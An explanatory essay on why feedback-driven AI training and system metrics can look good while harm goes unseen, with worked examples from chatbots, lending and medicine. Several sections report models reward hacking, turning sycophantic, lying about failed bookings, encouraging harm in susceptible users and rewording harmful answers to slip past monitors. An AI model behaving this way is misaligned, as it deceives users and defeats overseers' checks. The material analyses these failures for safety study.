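Jackson and colleagues still think live training makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users with work to finish will object. The company can then use each hack to find a fault in the training system. The short training cycle also lets it repair a fault within hours, though a new fault can spread just as fast.

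They also argue that training on real sessions removes the gap between training and use. Engineers can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not the programmer. The gap may matter even when the imitation is good. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) offers some support from outside coding. It reports that an agent recommended products better after training on shoppers' behaviour, and handled their objections better after training on what they said in the dialogue. Combining the two worked best.

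The argument about the gap seems strong to the extent that users can judge the result. The argument about bug reports is weaker. Jackson and colleagues say it holds if the reward captures what users want, but both hacks arose because the reward didn't. Nothing in the post indicates that users' objections exposed the second hack. Programmers are also unusually good judges of a product because broken code tends to fail in front of them, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets no such check.

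### A heart as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to get more of these reactions.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. If the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

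Users give a heart to only about one in 1,000 of the chatbot's replies, so the team first trained a reward model, a second network that estimates the probability that a reply will get one. They trained it on a million logged examples, raising the share with hearts to a tenth. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. The reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because few people like being refused.

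Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, varied the weight for hearts, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
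|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. It is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens. The larger gain is much more certain. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they achieved the 28% gain while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss.

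The goodbyes were a reward hack. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Otherwise the main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Warmth may make a chatbot less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. The researchers trained for warmth directly rather than for hearts, so their result is only suggestive evidence about Meta's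 chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. An update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put flattering and agreeing with users ahead of accuracy or good judgement. It also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger.

OpenAI's fullest account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the last stage of training, several reward signals scored the model's responses for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened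 the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but a made-up example can show their effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If it makes up half, with the same individual scores, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

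Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

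The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a detailed account on 2 May.

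For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. The restored version, from March, was also too sycophantic, so the rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest.

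It is hard to tell how much of this the thumbs reward caused, because OpenAI described its assessment as early and published no comparison with a version that had all the other changes but not that reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the thumbs data seemed to be new to the training, since OpenAI had collected it for a couple of years. The first statement, however, reads as though thumbs data was already used regularly in training.

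### When ratings reward agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Their idealized version of this training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

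Suppose that when a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0. With β = 1, the new share of agreement is 0.2*e* / (0.2*e* + 0.8), or about 40%. With β = 2, it is 65%. If the rewards were swapped, the share would fall from 20% to about 8% with β = 1. A model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% with β = 1 and the original rewards. Training therefore shifts the model toward the response raters prefer, and the shift in percentage points is largest when the original model was unsure.

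For each of many prompts in which the user was mistaken, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models, trained on human preferences, gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and favored correction on the rest. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the models favored agreement and fell on the others.

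Raters may prefer answers that agree with the questioner because agreement sounds kind, or because they share the questioner's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as a ChatGPT user does. They haven't tested this, and most of their evidence concerns reward models trained on annotators' comparisons rather than on users' clicks in a product.

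Sycophancy has sources other than ratings. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of open models through 741 saved stages of training. In most families, models already gave way to users before post-training, the stage in which developers use ratings. Later training made the average tendency stronger in some cases and weaker in others, but it largely determined which questions a released model gave way on, so two models with the same average score may fail on different questions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting earlier evidence on models without post-training, but cites a finding that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, which protects the user's self-image.

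### An experiment with susceptible users

Flattery is a fairly mild result of training on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already used simulated users to test whether such training could produce worse behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers collected the conversations with especially good and bad ratings, retrained the chatbot on them, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

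The experiments used four settings, with about 128,000 opening prompts in total. Users wanted support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or answers to political questions. In the booking setting, the chatbot's tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings.

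At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot for bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic in the therapy setting, where many real people would value a hard truth. They divided the users into a susceptible group, who gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged something like drug use, and a larger group who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The background text described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on that exact cue.

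An idealized example shows why training on users' ratings leads a chatbot to give harmful encouragement only to the users who reward it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users reward only encouragement and 980 reward only sound advice. A chatbot that always encourages gets 20 good ratings, one that always gives sound advice gets 980, and one that distinguishes the two groups gets all 1,000. The last chatbot's average rating is only two percentage points higher than that of the chatbot that always gives sound advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

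The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these standard tests didn't reveal the harm. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the trained model replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip.

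The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a strategy when the ratings reward it. It can't show how many real people would give those ratings, because the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users. They also admit that their harmful-advice setting was unrealistic. The same behaviour appeared in models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

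### What approval cannot reveal

Later evidence from real users partly supports the premise. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They used a language model to look for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over a decision that depended on the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

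The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The data can't show how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Some conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average among users who seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average among users who had acted on the assistant's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and many of them had already expressed regret. This suggests that ratings can reflect a harm if the user recognizes it before rating. A user who still believes the false story has no reason to complain, and regret that comes a month later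 is too late to affect the rating.

A missing reaction is also hard to interpret, since a reply without a heart may have been useless, harmful or good. People outside the conversation can't react to a reply even when it affects them, such as the former partner who receives a breakup message that Claude wrote, or the customers of a company whose programmer accepted insecure code.

A developer can offset some of this with other training signals. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite the risky behaviour. Selecting the answer the model scored highest from up to 32 candidates did not much change how common risky answers were. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, but it still gives little protection.

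Users can like a product less when it becomes safer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusions more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside experts judged it safer, while some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

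## Why can a system's own measurements look good while it does harm?

A product's ratings can miss harm even if every user rates honestly. The harm may fall on someone who never uses the product, or appear after the company has stopped measuring. An organisation may record outcomes only for the cases it decided one way, so harm in the other cases goes unrecorded. The system's action may also cause the outcome it predicted, so the harm is recorded as a correct prediction.

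### Harm outside the log and harm that comes late

A fraudster might ask a chatbot for a letter that will persuade pensioners to move their savings. If the letter works, he gives it a thumbs-up and comes back for more, so the company's log records a satisfied, returning user. The log doesn't record the pensioners' losses because the pensioners aren't users. The chatbot's score goes up because of the harm, since the harm is what the user wanted.

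The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds many documented cases of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. A chatbot company can search its logs for suspicious requests, but it would need bank records or police files to learn how much money people lost to scams.

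A system's measurements can look good because the harm appears only after the measurement period. Suppose a lender offers three-year loans and judges each new scoring model on the first six months of repayments. A model that favours people who can manage six payments but not thirty-six will pass. A three-year test would catch the problem, but by then the lender might have used the model for three years. Frequent updates also make late harm harder to trace. Cursor can release several versions of its coding agent in a day, so if a security hole is found a month later, someone has to work out which version wrote it.

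### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

Waiting longer doesn't help if the outcome never happens. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it lends the money. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the bank's own decisions select which cases get a label, or recorded outcome. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a decision system then come from the same system that people are trying to improve.

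Suppose a bank approves 400 loan applicants and 20 of them default, a rate of 5%. A new model rejects 100 of those 400, including 10 of the 20 who would have defaulted. The default rate appears to improve, falling to 10 in 300, or 3.3%, but the model has also rejected 90 people who would have repaid. The bank can't count these mistaken rejections because it only observes repayment on the loans it makes.

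The bank also can't tell how risky its applicants are as a whole. Under the original rule, the overall default rate could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the 600 rejected applicants would have defaulted, to 62%, if all of them would have. Processing a million more applications under the same rule would leave that range just as wide, so the bank has to narrow it with an assumption.

In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) makes the assumption explicit with a number, Γ, that limits how much the odds of default can differ between rejected and approved applicants with the same recorded details. If the bank in the example records no details, Γ = 1 means that both groups default at 5%. With Γ = 2, the rate among rejected applicants could be from 2.6% to 9.5%, and the overall rate from 3.5% to 7.7%. The bank's records can't determine Γ, so whoever chooses a value has to justify it on other grounds.

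The model that performs best on approved loans may not perform best on all applicants. Mansouri assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment was known for only 53,367 of them, about 14%. Nearly 181,000 applicants had credit scores below the company's minimum of 660, and none of them received a loan. The paper compares three models by their average error on the worst-predicted 5% of cases. A logistic regression that gave defaults double weight had the lowest error on approved loans but the highest estimated error on all applicants. That estimate uses Γ = 1 and extends the pattern among borrowers to scores below 660, which no borrower had. It therefore shows that the ranking is fragile, but not which model a lender should use.

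A second test used only loans with known outcomes. Mansouri hid about 55% of them in 20 patterns and tried to rank the models on the rest. Under the assumption that hidden loans behaved like similar visible ones, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. When it allowed for as much difference between them as the hiding had introduced, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs on the worst 5% of cases, all correctly, and left 23 undecided.

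*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, which lenders often use to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from approved ones. The results are still guesses, because the lender has never observed the rejected applicants as borrowers.

In other fields, another organization has already recorded the missing outcome. A hospital may not know about complications that another hospital treated, but it can link the two sets of records. It doesn't need to look up every patient. In Mansouri's loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty when the recovered cases were those that could change the result most, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. A bank can't look up the outcome of a loan it never made, so it would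 have to lend to some people it normally rejects.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar problems in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation. For instance, a doctor who doesn't order a test may never learn that the patient had the disease.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a hospital that records every patient's outcome promptly can be misled. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse outlook,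 so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who needed it go without and die sooner, as the model predicted.

We can calculate what happens to the model's AUC. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one survivor and one patient who died, in which the model gave the survivor the better outlook. A tie counts as half a pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

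In a hypothetical hospital, doctors treat two groups of 100 patients each, and 60 survive in the first group and 80 in the second. The model rates the first group's prospects as poor, so the hospital withholds treatment from that group, and only 20 of the group's next 100 patients survive.

| Policy | Survivors in group 1 | Survivors in group 2 | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0.62 |
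| Withhold treatment from group 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

At first there are 140 survivors and 60 deaths, which gives 8,400 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 80 × 40 = 3,200 of these pairs correctly, because the survivor is from group 2 and the patient who died is from group 1. In another 4,000 pairs, both patients are from the same group, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. AUC is therefore (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400, or about 0.62. After the change there are 10,000 pairs, with 6,400 ranked correctly and 3,200 tied, so AUC is 0.80. A check on the new patients would show that the model had improved a great deal, even though 40 more people had died.

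Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. Their definition of harm counts only the outcome that the model predicts. In the radiotherapy case, the patients who lose treatment also avoid its side effects, which a doctor would also want to weigh. The case is invented, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

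As with the hospital readmission model, a model can look like a failure because it succeeded. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 20 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. The model's AUC is again 0.62. Doctors start giving the drug to the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall to 20. Both groups now have the same rate, so the AUC drops to 0.5, the same as a coin toss, even though the model has prevented 20 heart attacks. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models with the most successful treatments may look the least accurate.

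Whether a rise in AUC is good news therefore depends on what doctors did before and whom they now treat.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
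| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

This table, adapted from van Amsterdam and colleagues, holds only in a simple setting with two groups, an earlier policy that treated both alike, and an unchanged mix of patients. Only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups means either the better-off group improved or the worse-off group declined. In the paper's simulations, some harmful policies raised AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects weren't extreme. The simulations used no patient data, so they can't show how often hospitals make this mistake.

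Calibration, another standard check, measures whether events happen as often as the model predicted. It would flag the harmful model in the worked example, which predicted survival of 60% and 80%, because only 20% of the first group now survive. But the successful heart-attack model would fail as well. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A failed check may therefore show that the model affected patients, but not whether it helped them.

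Retraining then removes even this warning. A model refitted to the new records predicts 20% and 80% and passes the calibration check, while the first group still goes untreated. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. A hospital excludes patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, who doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. If the machines later improve enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO to treat them.

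A prediction can block learning even if it doesn't change who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because a patient is predicted to die, when the patient would have died anyway. That patient's record looks the same as the record of someone who died after withdrawal but would have survived with treatment, so the hospital can't use either death to check the prediction.

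*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It adds that large datasets may include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those exceptions would help, though they are probably not typical, since a doctor who overrules the model may have noticed that the patient looks stronger than the score implies.

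A more direct test is to let randomly chosen doctors or wards use the model and compare their patients' survival with that of patients treated without it. In the worked example, 50% of patients would survive on wards with the model and 70% on wards without it, whatever the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best evidence. They trust before-and-after comparisons less, because other things in a hospital change at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues also value trials but warn that they are expensive, sometimes unethical, and slow enough for the model to be out of date when the results arrive.

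Researchers can also build models that predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Such a model would suit the radiotherapy hospital, but its old records include only treated patients, so no algorithm could learn from them that survival without treatment would be 20%. The hospital would need data from a trial, or from other hospitals whose untreated patients were comparable.

### A count of failures that nobody's monitoring caught

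In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) tries to count how often measurements miss real failures. The paper defines a failure as detectable if at least one of the operator's existing measurements gives a reading outside its normal range. If every reading looks normal despite the failure, the system is "evaluation-blind". On this definition, the same failure can be detectable in one organisation but not in another. In the worked example, the deaths are undetectable for a hospital that expects a high AUC and tracks nothing else, but they become detectable if it also tracks survival, which drops from 70% to 50%.

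Bajaj calls blindness incidental if an existing signal would reveal the failure but nobody is measuring that signal. Blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, as in the two houses whose thermometers and gas meters gave identical readings. An operator can fix incidental blindness by adding a chart to the dashboard, but fixing structural blindness requires a new source of information.

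The paper collects 50 incidents. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company experience and left out of the main figures. The other 36 come from court documents, regulators' files, academic papers, companies' own accounts and the press. An incident counts as silent if no alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. Nineteen of the 36 (53%) were silent, including eight of the 13 safety and compliance failures. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, presumably because a crashed server sets off an alarm.

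The figure is weaker than it looks. Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation itself, which are silent by the paper's definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer independently classified 20 of them and agreed every time, but as described, this check covered only the type of failure, not whether it was silent. Some of the cases also fit poorly under monitoring an AI system. In one, a lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT, and the measurement that failed was the lawyer's review. Another is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters and wasn't a learning system.

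The sample's deeper problem is a form of selective labels. If an alarm goes off and an engineer fixes the fault in ten minutes, no court or newspaper hears of it, so public records contain too few of the failures that monitoring caught. They also omit silent failures that nobody has discovered yet. Missing the caught failures makes the silent share too high, while missing the undiscovered ones makes it too low, and no one knows the size of either effect. Bajaj acknowledges that the sample leans towards severe, publicly reported incidents. It is good evidence that serious failures can get past monitoring, but it provides almost no information about how often this happens.

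### Adding the harm to the reward

If the reward leaves out a harm, adding it sometimes works well. Cursor's agent was escaping penalties by issuing broken commands, and Cursor stopped this by counting those commands as failures. Software can check each command immediately and reliably, so a low count means that few commands were broken.

Counting survivors would also have helped the radiotherapy hospital choose between the two policies. It would have compared 140 survivors with 100 and kept treating everyone. But it could have made this comparison only if it knew how many patients would survive under each policy.

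To remedy this, someone must think of the harm and find a way to measure it for everyone it affects, including people missing from the log. The measurement must arrive early enough to link the harm to a particular action, and it must cover the cases in which the system acted differently. A penalty for defaults, however large, wouldn't reveal the 90 reliable applicants the bank turned away.

A system must also measure the right thing. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives the example of estimating people's need for health care from what their care costs. Someone who can't get to a doctor costs very little, however ill they are. A system that used cost in its reward would treat such people as healthy, and its designers might believe they had already dealt with unmet need.

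Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Imagine a chatbot that gives 100 harmful answers in every 10,000. An automatic monitor flags 80 of them and misses the other 20 because of how they are worded. The company trains the chatbot to avoid being flagged, and continues until the monitor flags nothing. Suppose that half of the 80 flagged answers become safe, while the other half keep their harmful content in wording that the monitor misses. The chatbot now gives 60 harmful answers in every 10,000, and the monitor flags none of them.

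Training reduced harm by 40%, but the monitor's count fell by 100%, and it detects none of the 60 harmful answers that remain. Before training, the company could estimate the total by adding 25% to the number of flags. Now it can't, because the count would be zero whether the chatbot gave 60 harmful answers or none.

As with the broken commands, this requires no intention to deceive. If new wording lowers the monitor's reading as much as new content does, training won't favor the new content.

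Some experiments fit this account. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter a booking chatbot's training data, the chatbot switched from lying to subtler pressure. Bajaj cites research in which a reward model's scores kept rising after human ratings of the answers' quality had begun to fall. Bengio and colleagues warn that too much training for human approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic, and report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. None of these sources measures how often monitors fail under training, and that rate surely varies with the monitor.

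Training against one monitor can also weaken a system that relies on several. Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards because each one is imperfect. If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful answers, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. Once a model has been trained until the first monitor flags nothing, only the second can catch the harmful answers that remain. It misses 20% of them, or more if the wording that fools the first monitor tends to fool the second.

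### Keeping a measure out of training

Alternatively, the company in the chatbot example could use the monitor only for checking. It would leave the flags out of the reward and try to reduce harm another way, perhaps by removing bad advice from the training data. If the mix of harmful answers stayed about the same, the monitor would still catch four in five, and a drop from 80 flags to 40 would mean that harm had roughly halved. Adam and colleagues used an untouched test set in this way in their intensive-care simulation.

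The drawback is that the company knows of 80 harmful answers and doesn't train the chatbot to avoid them. It can still block each flagged answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. But the monitor can then affect training indirectly. If users give low ratings to the message that replaces a blocked answer, and the company trains the chatbot on those ratings, the chatbot will learn to give answers that the monitor lets through.

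People can also optimise against a measure that the algorithm never uses. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a chatbot, each of which gives harmful answers 5% of the time, and checks 400 answers from each. The average version will have 20 harmful answers, but by luck the best will have about 12. If the team releases that version, the team will report a rate of 3% when the true rate is 5%. Checking that version again on fresh answers would correct the error. A second check would not help if the team had spent months keeping whatever changes lowered the monitor's count, because the surviving versions might have learned to give harmful answers that the monitor misses.

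Training on a measure is riskier when the system can easily change the reading without changing the harm. It is hard to lower a hospital's death count except by keeping patients alive or sending them elsewhere, and the hospital can follow up with those who leave, so training on the count is fairly safe. If the measure is another language model's rating of whether an answer is manipulative, the system may be able to improve the rating just by rewording the answer, so the case for keeping the rating out of training is much stronger.

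A company can train on one measure and keep another out of training, provided the second uses different information. For example, people could read a random sample of the answers that the monitor passed. After the training in the example, 1,000 such answers would contain about six harmful ones, enough for careful readers to notice that the monitor's count of zero was wrong. Reading answers is slow and expensive, and readers also miss things. But if a company has only one monitor for a serious harm and trains against it before arranging any other check, it won't know whether the training removed the harm or hid it.

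## What can statistical monitoring of a live system detect?

A measure kept out of training is useful only if people can tell a real change in it from ordinary variation. Suppose a model's error rate rose from 10% last month to 12% this month. The increase could be chance, a harmless change in who uses the system, or the start of a serious failure. Most statistical methods for telling these apart look for drift, which is a change over time in the system's inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them.

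### Three types of drift

Suppose a clinic uses a model that estimates, from a patient's age and symptoms, the chance that the patient has flu. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, after a school opens near a clinic, the clinic sees more children, but a child with given symptoms is as likely to have flu as before.

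Label shift is a change in how common different outcomes are, P(Y), without a change in what cases with a given outcome look like, P(X|Y). For example, more patients have flu in winter, but flu still causes the same symptoms.

In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes. If a new flu strain causes little fever, for example, patients without a fever are more likely to have flu than those in the old records were.

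These types can overlap. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. In summer, when 10% of patients have flu, 47% of those with a fever have flu (0.08 / 0.17). In winter, when 40% have flu, the figure is 84% (0.32 / 0.38). The symptoms of flu are the same, but a model that still estimates 47% in winter greatly underestimates the chance that a patient with a fever has flu.

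Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that real changes often fit neither of the first two types. For example, a virus can spread and mutate at the same time. They prefer to divide shifts into harmful and benign. A harmful shift raises the model's average loss, such as its error rate, by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. This sense of "harmful" covers only the model's performance, so it would not apply to a chatbot that gets better at writing letters for a fraudster.

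### Comparing inputs

The quickest check compares recent inputs with older ones. An engineer saves a reference sample, perhaps the training data, and collects a window of recent inputs, such as the past day's. Software measures the distance between the two distributions, or tests whether both samples could come from the same distribution, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The check doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so it can react within minutes on a busy system.

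Statistical monitoring can't separate harmful change from harmless change. Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants applied by phone last year and 50.5% do now. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, that difference could easily arise by chance. With a million in each, it is seven times its standard error, so a test will find a highly significant shift, even though the shift may not affect any loan decisions.

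A check on a model's inputs can also miss harmful change. If the same kinds of people apply for loans but a recession makes them default more often, the inputs look normal. Comparing the model's predictions over time doesn't help either, because a fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs.

People also cannot reliably judge by eye which shifts matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then gave it digits with motion blur, with zigzag lines across them, or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently raised the network's error rate beyond the tolerance, though to a person it looks like the least serious of the three changes.

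### Adding up errors as outcomes arrive

A more direct method is to compare each prediction with its outcome. This can separate harmful from benign shifts, at least in the narrow sense, but only once the outcomes are known. When a model predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, anyone checking a prediction may have to wait the full 30 days.

Once the errors are known, a control chart helps people decide when there are too many. Factories have long used these charts to monitor production lines. The simplest kind raises an alarm when one period's reading is unusually high. The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954 and also detects small increases that persist.

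Suppose a model normally makes 10 errors in every 100 predictions, and its owner wants to know if that rate noticeably rises. Each week the chart takes the number of errors in 100 predictions, subtracts 12 (the normal 10 plus 2 for slack), and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 15.

| Week | Errors | Errors minus 12 | Running total |
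|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 17 | +5 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | +3 | 12 |
| 7 | 18 | +6 | 18 |

The CUSUM chart raises an alarm in week 7, four weeks after the last normal reading. A simple chart with its limit at 19 errors, three standard deviations above the average, would not have raised an alarm at any point. If errors had jumped to 30 in a single week, both charts would have raised an alarm immediately. Lowering the CUSUM limit produces earlier alarms but also more false ones.

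### Checking continuously

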